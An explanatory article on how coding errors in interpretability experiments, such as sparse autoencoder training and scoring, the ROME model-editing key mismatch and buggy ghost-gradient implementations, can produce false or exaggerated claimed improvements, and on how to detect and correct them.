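# Ruling out implementation bugs behind claimed interpretability improvements

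## How a code error can look like a better result

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In language models, it works mainly with activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. People can seldom say what a single number in these lists represents, because it is high for many unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore build tools to make activations easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time, in the hope that each unit represents one recognisable thing. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

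New versions of both tools appear often, and their developers usually report that the new version scores better than the old one. The improvement may be real, but the code may also contain an implementation bug, meaning it computes something other than what its developers intended or described. A bug can raise the new method's score or lower the old method's, and the published comparison shows a gain either way. Which check will expose the bug depends largely on where in the experiment it is.

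### The four stages of an experiment

The researcher runs text through a language model, collects the activations from one place in it, trains the SAE or probe on them, and scores the result. For the first two steps, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cut or padded texts to 128 tokens and ran them through Pythia-70M, a small open language model. It took the activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and stored 210,000 vectors of 512 numbers each for all later training.

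A typical error in running the model is to read from the wrong layer. Code usually counts layers from zero. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, layer 0 is the first block after the embedding, so "layer 3" means the fourth block. Someone who takes it for the third collects activations one block too early. The vectors still have the right length, so the SAE trains on them without raising an error. *cnn debugging*, a set of university lecture slides, lists other common mistakes in running a trained model: forgetting to load the weights, leaving the model in training mode, and preparing the input incorrectly. A rewritten copy of the language model may also use a slightly different activation function from the original.

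Code that collects activations has to handle the first token of a text carefully, because in many models its activation is far larger than any other. *Gemma Scope* left out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, along with padding, while *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* kept all 128 positions. Both choices are legitimate, but the code has a bug if it drops the first token in training and counts it in scoring, or if it keeps the token when the paper reports leaving it out.

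**Training.** The standard SAE, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it down, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is one activation vector and $f(x)$ has one entry for each latent. A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE; many papers call it a feature. There are many more latents than numbers in $x$. The encoder computes how strongly $x$ points in each latent's direction, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so that a latent is either off or positive. The decoder multiplies each active latent by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the results up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training lowers the loss

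$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a poorer reconstruction.

These equations require every column of $W_{dec}$ to have length one. Without this constraint, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, training can shrink $f$ and lengthen the columns by the same factor, which makes the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. If a programmer leaves out the line that rescales the columns, the code runs without an error message but trains an SAE with hardly any pressure towards sparsity.

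*Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, describes a bug in which the programmer updates the biases by the rule $b \leftarrow b - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and forgets to multiply $\alpha$ by the gradient. The biases then decrease at every step regardless of the data, but the weights may adapt to compensate, so the output may look normal. In an SAE, decreasing encoder biases would also make latents harder to activate, so fewer might fire on each token, and the bug could look like an improvement in sparsity.

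If a latent's input to ReLU is negative on all the data, its output is always zero and, as *A note on ghost grads* explains, no gradient reaches its encoder weights. Such a latent is called dead, and ordinary training no longer changes it. Remedies such as ghost gradients exist, but each adds code that could contain a bug.

A probe is much simpler to train. Most are logistic regressions, which compute a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ from a weighted sum of the activations $x$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

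**Scoring.** For a probe the usual score is accuracy on examples held back from training. For an SAE two numbers matter most. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Loss recovered is the share of the language model's performance that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

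$CE$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. $CE_{zero}$ is that loss when zeros replace the activations. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%.

The denominator of loss recovered varies greatly with where the SAE is inserted. In layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the original loss was 2.54, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that zeroing the residual stream raised the loss to 19.59, while zeroing the feed-forward output raised it only to 2.69. An SAE that adds 0.05 to the loss would therefore have a loss recovered of 99.7% at the residual stream but only about two-thirds at the feed-forward output. Code that inserts the reconstruction at the feed-forward output but takes $CE_{zero}$ from the residual stream would make a mediocre SAE look almost perfect.

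Because $\lambda$ trades sparsity against accuracy, researchers train several SAEs with different values of it and compare whole curves of loss recovered against L0. A Pareto improvement means better reconstruction at the same L0, or lower L0 at the same reconstruction. An averaging error can create the appearance of one. Suppose half the positions in a batch are padding, and the code sets the latents to zero there but still divides by the total number of positions. An SAE with a true L0 of 60 will then appear to have an L0 of 30.

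With probes, the corresponding danger is a leaked label, where the input contains the answer. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) mentions a model that receives what it should predict as input because of an off-by-one error. For example, a probe might be trained to predict the next token from the activation at the current token. If the code reads the activation one position too late, the language model has already received that next token as input, and the probe's accuracy rises sharply.

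### Why the program keeps running

Ordinary software often stops when something is wrong, such as a missing file or a list of the wrong length. Neural network training mostly carries on, and Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse". This happens because gradient descent lowers whatever loss the code computes, and the remaining weights adjust to the faulty component. In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors some training images left to right but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored images and mirror its answers for them. In another, a reshaping error mixes numbers from different examples in a batch, and the network typically learns to ignore the numbers from other examples.

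Such an error may be hard to notice, as an experiment by Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggests. Their gated SAE has one path that determines which latents are active and another that determines how strongly. An extra loss term trains the first path, and the code has to block that term's gradient from reaching the decoder. To test whether the block mattered, they removed it. The resulting SAEs were worse, but they still trained and produced a curve of loss recovered against L0. A programmer who forgot the block would have seen only this weaker curve, with no better one to compare it to.

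Errors are also hard to detect because nobody knows in advance what numbers a new method should produce. *Practical Methodology* gives the example of a classifier that reaches 5% test error on a new task, where there is no direct way to tell whether 5% is what the algorithm should give or the result of a defect. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an L0 of 50 and 97% loss recovered. Good summary statistics don't settle the question either. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes SAEs that were "still quite good" despite an error in their ghost gradients, but it also mentions earlier training runs with deceptively good statistics. Those runs had produced dense latents, which fire on more than 1% of tokens, help reconstruction a great deal, and are generally impossible to interpret.

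Two errors can also offset each other, which *cnn debugging* lists as something to check. Fixing only one of them may then make the score worse, which tempts the programmer to undo the fix.

Most bugs in training code make the affected method perform worse. When such a bug weakens the old method's SAE, it enlarges the new method's lead just as a real advance would. Scoring bugs don't necessarily lower scores, and *Practical Methodology* counts them among the most devastating because they can make a system appear to perform well when it does not. Researchers are also more likely to look for a mistake when their new method scores badly than when it scores well and they have a result to write up.

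### What correcting the code can cure

A gain can be false or exaggerated even when the code has no bugs. The cause may be the method's design, a weak baseline (the older method used for comparison) or chance, and debugging doesn't help with any of these.

The L1 penalty has a design flaw that makes latents too weak even when the code is correct. If an activation of length $a$ lies exactly along one latent's direction, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the latent's strength, and it is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, the trained latent settles at 9, although 10 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Researchers call this effect shrinkage. Fixing it requires changing the equation, which the gated SAE does by applying the penalty only to the path that decides which latents are active. To see how much of the gated SAE's gain came from this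 fix, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ordinary SAEs, froze their directions and corrected only the strengths of the active latents. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with gated SAEs, so they attribute most of the improvement to better directions.

A baseline is weak when the old method runs as described but with too few latents, too little computing power or a badly chosen learning rate. Gated SAEs need up to 1.5 times the training computation of ordinary SAEs of the same size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents, and on the smallest of their language models they also tuned the baseline's learning rate. The gated SAEs' lead was wider against baselines of equal size. The code worked in both comparisons, but the size of the gain depended on how the baseline was set up, a problem that only fair tuning and equal training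 computation can address.

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, so two runs of the same correct code yield different SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with different seeds and counted a latent as shared if the other run contained one pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the language model's predictions had no counterpart in another run. With one type of SAE, training failed to work properly for one seed but worked for the others. A difference between one run of the old method and one run of the new may therefore be due to chance, so comparisons need more runs. Differences in human ratings may also be due to chance when the sample is small. When raters scored latents for interpretability on a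 scale from 0 to 2, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a mean advantage of 0.13 for the gated SAEs, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A significance test gave p = 0.06, and they claimed only that the two kinds were similarly interpretable.

The categories can be hard to tell apart from outside. In one part of Gemma-7B's last layers, loss recovered came out above 100%, as if the SAE's imperfect copy worked better than the original activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this apparent bug to their data, which differed from the text Google had trained the model on. Even replacing every activation at that spot with the average lowered the loss. A bug could also produce a real improvement. The same researchers think it plausible that pruning weakly active latents from ordinary SAEs would close some of the gap to gated ones. If so, the faulty bias update described earlier, which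 makes latents harder to activate, might actually improve an SAE, and the published explanation for the better score would be wrong.

### A worked example: the first token

In an illustrative example, a text has 128 tokens. The first token's activation has a norm (length) of 3,000, and the other 127 activations have a norm of 100 each. An SAE reconstructs the first activation perfectly and misses 30% of the squared norm of the rest.

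| | Squared norm | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 9,000,000 | 0 |
| Other 127 tokens | 1,270,000 | 381,000 |
| All 128 tokens | 10,270,000 | 381,000 |

If the scoring code counts the first token, the SAE's error is 381,000 out of 10,270,000, or about 3.7%. If the code leaves that token out, the same SAE's error is 381,000 out of 1,270,000, or 30%. The order of averaging also matters. If the code calculates a percentage for each token and then takes the mean, the error is 29.8% even with the first token included, because that token now counts no more than any other.

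Suppose a second SAE, the supposed improvement, also reconstructs the first token perfectly but has a 35% error on the rest. It is worse than the older SAE, which has a 30% error on those same tokens. But if the first token is included only when scoring the second SAE, its error is 4.3%, and it appears to have cut the older SAE's error to about a seventh.

This is a bug if the code departs from the paper's description, or applies one rule to the paper's own SAE and another to the baseline. Correcting it then removes the gain. If the paper says that the first token is included, and the code treats both SAEs alike, the code is correct and the low percentage is a weakness of the metric. Differing definitions in two published codebases can have the same effect even when neither contains a mistake.

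Real models come close to these proportions and sometimes exceed them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, the norm of the residual stream is more than ten times larger at the first position than at other positions, except in the early layers and the last layer. SAEs reconstruct the first position with a very small relative error. Yet in the layers with these large norms, replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions harms predictions at the first position more than predictions elsewhere, so a low reconstruction error there does not show that the SAE has kept what the model needs.

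Delisle and Tan measured the distortion across a range of models. They split the activations into the single direction that holds most of the variance, which very large activations of this kind create, and everything else. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported error. In the invented text above, the first token holds 87.6% of the squared norm, which gives a factor of about 8, the ratio of 30% to 3.7%. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

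Leaving out the first token corrects the score in only some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so an evaluation of that model can still report an error hundreds of times too small, even if it drops the first token exactly as the paper describes.

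## Comparing the code with the published equations

The easiest way to look for an implementation bug is to read the code next to the paper, which doesn't require running a model. For every symbol in an equation, the researcher finds the variable that holds it, works out how the program computes that variable, and checks that the symbol stands for the same quantity wherever it occurs. In 2024, a comparison like this overturned a published conclusion about ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a single fact in a language model by altering one of its weight matrices.

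### How ROME edits a fact

ROME is an interpretability tool because its developers built it to test a hypothesis about how language models recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence that feed-forward modules in a model's middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. If so, changing one of these modules should be enough to change a fact the model recalls, such as making it place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

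A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first helps turn the incoming activation into a list of numbers called the key, $k$. The second, $W$, turns the key into the module's output, called the value, so that $v = Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that holds a value for every key. To insert a new fact, it needs a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

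$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur. The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value they want and the value the module gives now. The added matrix is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. When it is applied to $k_*$, the row times $k_*$ equals the denominator, so the two cancel and leave exactly $v_* - Wk_*$.

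The key for a subject varies with the words in front of it. Meng and colleagues therefore generated 50 random snippets of 2 to 10 tokens, put each in front of the subject, and used the average of the resulting keys as $k_*$. They used gradient descent to search for $v_*$, an output that makes the model predict the new answer while keeping its predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the old ones.

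### Disabling edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli examined what happens when ROME makes many edits to the same model. They drew four random sets of 1,000 statements from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for use in editing, and inserted them one after another into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. At first almost every edit succeeded, although the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. After 100 to 1,000 edits, it collapsed abruptly, losing nearly all the earlier edits and failing at the tasks, and could not be edited further.

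Edits to individual facts caused the collapse. When the researchers made one of these edits first on a fresh model, that model collapsed too. They called these disabling edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did.

Gupta and colleagues called this "a fundamental limitation of ROME". They conjectured that models store a fact in several layers, so forcing a change into one layer can make the model unstable. MEMIT, a related method that spreads each edit over several layers, produced no disabling edits. The conjecture fitted the results, but it relied on the assumption that the code, which came from ROME's developers, implemented ROME's equation.

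### Two keys where the equation has one

Two months later, Gupta and Anumanchipalli returned to the problem with another co-author. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first searched the method's mathematics for a reason why some updates should be so large, and found none. They then read the code and noticed that it uses two different keys. One is the average over random prefixes, here written $\bar{k}$. The other, $k_0$, comes from the bare prompt with nothing in front of it. The change to $W$ is on the left as the paper gives it and on the right as the code computes it:

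$$\Delta_{paper} = \frac{(v_* - W\bar{k})\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}\,\bar{k}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_0)\,(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^{\top}\,k_0}$$

This mistake is easy to make because the program computes the key twice, in separate files, and each file looks sensible by itself. One file averages over the prefixes to get $C^{-1}\bar{k}$. The other collects the module's current input and output for the bare prompt only. The code also rescales $C^{-1}\bar{k}$ to length one, which the equation does not. This difference is harmless because the vector occurs once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the rescaling cancels out. Programs seldom follow formulas symbol for symbol, so anyone comparing the two has to check each difference.

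The mismatch in the denominator can make the update enormous. With $\bar{k}$ in both places, the denominator behaves like a squared length, so it is always positive and is small only if the key itself is small. With two different keys, it can be any number, including one close to zero.

As an invented example, suppose keys have two numbers and $C$ is the identity matrix, so it drops out. Let $\bar{k} = (2, 1)$ and $k_0 = (1, -1.9)$. The paper's denominator is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, while the code's is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1.9 = 0.1$. If the gap in the numerator is about the same size in both, the code's update is 50 times the correct size. This excess also affects unrelated text. If such text has the key $(1, 1)$, the correct update shifts the module's output by $3/5$ of the gap, but the code shifts it by 30 times the gap.

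The usual test of an edit could not reveal this, because it uses the bare prompt. Multiplying $\Delta_{code}$ by $k_0$ gives exactly $v_* - Wk_0$, so for that prompt the module returns the value the researchers wanted, however large the update is. The edits that made the model useless in the January experiments therefore counted as successful.

### What the correction changed

Gupta and colleagues wrote two consistent versions. The first, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as the paper prescribes, and the second, p-ROME, uses the bare key everywhere. They tested all three versions on 5,000 CounterFact edits, made separately (each on a fresh copy of the model) and sequentially (all on the same copy).

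The overall score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, how often it does so on paraphrased prompts, and how often it keeps the right answer for related facts about other subjects.

| Version | Keys in the update | GPT-J, separate edits | GPT-J, sequential edits | GPT-2 XL, separate edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
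| Original code | averaged and bare | 89.32 | 57.53 | 89.35 |
| r-ROME | averaged only | 92.22 | 80.20 | 89.18 |
| p-ROME | bare only | 91.42 | 75.64 | 87.15 |

The difference is clearest with sequential edits. After 5,000 of them, the original code scored 62% on the edited facts, 59% on paraphrases and 52% on related facts. Each score comes from comparing two answers, so choosing at random would give about 50%, not far below these results. With r-ROME, the model still preferred the new answer for 98% of the edited facts and 96% of the paraphrases. The updates were also orders of magnitude smaller, and the sudden collapse disappeared.

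p-ROME also avoided the collapse, even though it doesn't average over prefixes at all. The collapse therefore came from mixing the two kinds of key, and neither kind causes it alone. Averaging seems to help an edit carry over to other wordings, which is why Meng and colleagues introduced it. In separate edits on GPT-2 XL, r-ROME reached 96% on paraphrases and p-ROME 89%.

The correction's effect is much harder to see on separate edits, and on GPT-2 XL the score fell slightly, from 89.35 to 89.18. A few disabling edits among thousands hardly change an average, especially if the score counts them as successes. A programmer who had fixed the keys and run only this test might well have put the bug back.

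The correction also fixed only part of the problem. Even with r-ROME, the percentage for related facts on GPT-J was 81% after separate edits and only 60% after 5,000 sequential ones, so edits still affected other facts. Gupta and colleagues report that the updates keep growing as edits accumulate and that performance on language tasks still declines at scale. This is the gradual kind of damage, one of the two kinds they had described in January. They call it an inherent limitation of ROME. That may be right, but they had said much the same about disabling edits before they read the code.

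The January comparison with MEMIT also needs rechecking. It listed single edits that disable the model as a weakness that ROME has and MEMIT lacks, but this weakness came from ROME's code. *Rebuilding ROME* compares only versions of ROME, so it does not show how large MEMIT's lead would be over a corrected ROME.

### Why only some facts triggered the bug

The code mixed the keys in every edit, yet most edits did no serious harm. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), who found the mismatch independently at about the same time, explained why in *The Fall of ROME*. They measured the numerator and the denominator of the update separately for facts that made a model collapse and for 1,000 facts that didn't. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the normal ones. In GPT-J, the averages were 0.04 and 12.78. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two,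 so the team checked how the code computed the denominator and found that it mixed the two keys.

Their corrected version, C-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, as r-ROME does. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. Unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 69. The most harmful single edit with the original code raised it to 26,085, while editing the same set of facts with C-ROME raised it to at most 71.

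In nearly all the facts that caused collapse in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. In these models, the first token's activations differ greatly from those of all later tokens, for example in their huge norm. A random prefix moves the subject away from the first position, so the averaged key is normal while the bare key is not. For other facts the two keys are similar, so mixing them matters little. Yang and colleagues confirmed this explanation by putting random text before the prompts that had caused collapse, which made the bare keys look like those of normal cases.

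Llama2-7b, a language model from Meta, did not collapse on those facts, because its tokenizer puts a special token at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, the model collapsed too. Llama2-7b also has its own collapse cases, on 21 of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact. The correction prevents these as well, but their pattern remains unexplained.

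Preventing the collapse did not make these edits succeed. C-ROME inserted the new fact in only 5% of the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, compared with typically more than 90% of normal cases. C-ROME stores the new value under the averaged key, but the test prompt begins with the subject and so produces the unusual bare key, for which the module doesn't return the new value. When Yang and colleagues also put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100% in both models. This confirms their explanation, but it also makes the test easier for the method than normal use, where people wouldn't normally add a random prefix. Even with prefixes, the new fact carried over to paraphrases in only 17% of the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

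The bug had thus hidden a weakness in the published method. The original code forced the right output for the bare prompt but wrecked the model. With the corrected code, the model stays intact, but the equation often fails to insert the fact when the subject comes first in the prompt.

### When the text is wrong

When code and paper disagree, either may contain the mistake. For ROME, the derivation showed that the code was wrong, since the published equation solves a problem with one key and the code's mix of two keys does not. The README for the corrected ROME code, which ecosyste.ms reproduces on its *Rebuilding ROME* page, misstates the original code's formula by putting the bare key twice in the denominator. The paper *Rebuilding ROME* has the bare key there once, next to the averaged one, and the code agrees with the paper. The difference matters because a denominator with the same key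 twice cannot come close to zero through a mismatch, so the README's formula would not account for the collapse.

A misprint in a training recipe can mislead people who have no code to compare it with. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) described how the company's interpretability team trains sparse autoencoders. The page originally gave the range of the decoder's random starting weights as $-1/n$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the length of an activation vector. A note at the top of the page now corrects this to $-1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the misprinted limit is $1/4{,}096$, which is 64 times smaller than the correct limit of $1/64$.

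A short calculation could have raised suspicion. If $n$ weights are spread evenly between $-a$ and $a$, the vector they form typically has length $a\sqrt{n/3}$. With $a = 1/\sqrt{n}$, each latent's direction starts with a length of about 0.58 for any size of language model. With $a = 1/n$, the length is about 0.009 for $n = 4{,}096$ and shrinks as models get larger. This dependence on model size is hard to reconcile with the rest of the recipe, which rescales the activations so that the same sparsity setting means the same thing in models of different sizes.

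Code written from either version would run. Anthropic does not report how much the smaller range harms training, but a team that trained a baseline with the first version would have unknowingly started from the wrong weights. A reviewer who compared correct code with that version would have wrongly reported a bug.

Other errors in a recipe are easier to catch. The same page still gives the decoder matrix $n$ rows and $o$ columns, where $o$ is the length of the output. It should have $o$ rows and $m$ columns, because the equation multiplies it by a list of $m$ latents to produce $o$ numbers. A programmer who copied the printed shape would normally get an error message at once. The page also recommends values "around 10" for the sparsity coefficient in one place and a default of 20 in another, but neither value would trigger an error message.

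In the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the mistake was in the mathematics. The paper measures shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias, $\gamma$, which is below one when an SAE's reconstructions are systematically too short. A reader questioned the formula online, and one of the paper's authors agreed that it was wrong. The paper defines $\gamma$ as the value that minimises a certain expression, and the author had rearranged that expression incorrectly.

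Such a step can change the result, even though $\hat{x}/\gamma = x$ and $\hat{x} = \gamma x$ are the same equation. An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so minimising the squared difference between the two sides gives a different $\gamma$ in each form. For example, if the activation is $x = (10, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (8, 4)$, minimising $\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma - x \rVert^2$ gives $\gamma = 1$, which means no shrinkage, while minimising $\lVert \hat{x} - \gamma x \rVert^2$ gives $\gamma = 0.8$.

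The author also acknowledged an error in a second equation, where the derivation had used the reconstruction loss after the best rescaling instead of the loss before it. The two losses are equal when there is no shrinkage and close when $\gamma$ is near one, which the author thought was probably why the team had not noticed. The team planned to correct both equations and update the graphs, so the code had presumably computed the wrong formula too. In that case, comparing the code with the paper would not have revealed the error. A reader has to derive the formula again to find an error that the code and the text share.

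### Errors that no equation describes

The equations in a paper cover only part of what its code does. ROME's update, for instance, contains the matrix $C$, which the program computes once from a large sample of text and then stores. If the program later loaded another layer's matrix, the line that carries out the update would still match the equation. Comparing the code with the equations would also not reveal the padding error described earlier, which halves an SAE's apparent L0, because the equations for the encoder, decoder and loss apply to one activation vector at a time and don't specify which positions in a text to count.

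Checking one implementation of a method also doesn't rule out bugs in others. EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, has its own versions of ROME and MEMIT. In November 2024, its maintainers fixed computational bugs related to both and updated a results table in a paper comparing editing methods.

Scoring is even further removed from the equations. Changing the test prompts raised C-ROME's success rate on GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 5% to 100%, with no change to the update equation. EasyEdit originally scored edits with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking the next one. An edited model that gets the first token wrong can therefore still earn credit for the second. In March 2025 the maintainers added an alternative that they consider closer to real use. Checking the code against ROME's update equation would not show which of these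 two methods produced a published score.

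## Correcting the error and running the experiment again

To learn how much a coding error matters, a researcher has to correct it, change nothing else, and repeat the experiment. In ROME's case, the sudden collapse disappeared once the code used one kind of key throughout. In February 2024, bugs came to light in two implementations of ghost gradients, a technique for reviving dead latents. Correcting one bug made the technique work better, but correcting the other made the results worse.

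### How ghost gradients work

A dead latent takes up memory and computing time without contributing to the reconstruction. The older remedy, resampling, periodically interrupts training to give dead latents new weights, chosen to fit activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Each round disturbs the rest of the SAE, so training has to continue until the loss settles again. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement.

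The SAE first processes an activation $x$ as usual, which leaves a reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The code then runs the dead latents a second time by themselves, with an exponential in place of the ReLU, and trains them to predict that error:

$$f_{ghost} = \exp\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big) \quad \text{(dead latents only)}$$

$$L_{ghost} = \lVert \gamma\, W_{dec}\, f_{ghost} - (x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

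*A note on ghost grads* gives this form. Its author wrote the note after seeing a couple of codebases that wrongly added the decoder bias to the dead latents' output. Jermyn and Templeton counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for two million tokens.

The exponential is always positive and increasing, so a dead latent gets a gradient even when its input is below zero. The factor $\gamma$ scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the error. Because this output is shorter than the error, the gradient tends to strengthen latents that point in a useful direction. A latent can only get stronger if its input rises, and once the input passes zero, the latent also fires under the ordinary ReLU.

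The code multiplies $L_{ghost}$ by a second factor that makes it as large as the reconstruction loss, then adds it to the usual loss. The code must treat this factor as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, the added term would equal the reconstruction loss whatever weights the dead latents had, so those weights would get no gradient from it. The loss printed at that step would be the same with or without this bug.

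Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents and often none. The resulting SAEs were at least as good as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The technique roughly doubled the computation for training an SAE, but they often found this worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very large SAE could be dead even with resampling.

### An exponential in the wrong place

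Joseph Bloom used ghost gradients to train 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, which he published in early February 2024. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he listed the technique among the reasons training had become much faster. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours, including three rounds of resampling, to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. Now he could train one with about 25,000 latents on 300 million tokens in three hours, with similar L0 and reconstruction quality. He reasoned that ghost gradients kept so many latents alive that a smaller SAE was enough.

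By the next day, someone had pointed out an error in the code. It computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$, where $z$ is a latent's input, instead of $\exp(z)$. For a dead latent with $z = -2$, the correct value is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The slope is also 0.135, because the exponential function is its own derivative. In the faulty version, the ReLU turns $-2$ into 0, so the exponential returns 1. A slightly higher or lower $z$ would also give 1, so the slope is 0 and the encoder gets no signal, which is the problem ghost gradients were meant to solve.

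The decoder still got a signal, but because every dead latent output 1 on every input, the extra loss pushed all their decoder directions the same way, towards the average error. That alone could lower the ghost loss during training, so a programmer watching it fall might well have concluded that the technique was working.

Bloom wrote that the error made his results quite surprising, and he ran ablations (repeated runs with one component changed or removed) to find out why. He described the outcome in words, without figures. Ghost gradients had not worked as intended. The later layers had few dead latents because he had cut the number of latents at about the same time, and smaller SAEs tend to have fewer dead latents. He wrote in a later edit that he had "obscured the buggy implementation" by making this cut. He found that the number of dead latents fell further with the correct formula.

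The results for individual layers fit this account. All the latents in layers 6 to 11 were alive, although the faulty code could hardly have revived any that died. The dead latents were in the early layers, making up 20% of those in layers 0 and 2 and 14% in layer 3. The smaller SAE and shorter training also fully explain the reduction in training time. Training half as many latents on 30% of the tokens takes 15% of the computation, which reduces 20 hours to three. Ghost gradients could have helped only indirectly, by allowing these cuts without a loss of quality.

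Other factors may also have kept latents alive. Bloom had added a learning-rate warm-up, which starts training with small steps, and had seen it make a fairly large difference before he began using ghost gradients. He had also chosen a better starting value for the decoder bias. Georg Lang pointed out to him that activations get larger in later layers while the L1 coefficient stayed the same, so the pressure towards sparsity was weaker there. Weaker pressure should kill fewer latents.

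Bloom withdrew the claim that ghost gradients were behind the low number of dead latents in the SAEs he had published. The SAEs' scores did not depend on that claim. GPT-2's loss with reconstructed activations was between 3.32 and 3.57, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model, and the error does not change what the published weights do. The general claim that ghost gradients reduce the number of dead latents also held, although the evidence for it now came from the corrected code. The download page for the weights, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, still gives ghost gradients as the method for avoiding dead latents.

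### A bug that lowered the loss

Later that month, Tom Conerly reported a bug in Anthropic's implementation. For some number of steps at the start of training, the code marked every latent as dead, so the ghost loss applied to all of them. When the team fixed the bug and reran the experiment, the training loss got worse. This loss included only the squared error and the L1 penalty. Totals that included the ghost term would not have been comparable, because the two versions apply it to different latents.

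Conerly did not publish the number of steps or the size of the difference. The January recipe does not mention that all latents count as dead at first. If the January results came from the faulty code, as seems likely, a team that carefully followed the recipe would have got a worse SAE than Anthropic did. The team might then have searched its own code for a bug that was in Anthropic's.

Conerly also narrowed the original claim. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer language models, but in early experiments they made little difference on larger ones. The team did not think it had a good understanding of when and why they helped.

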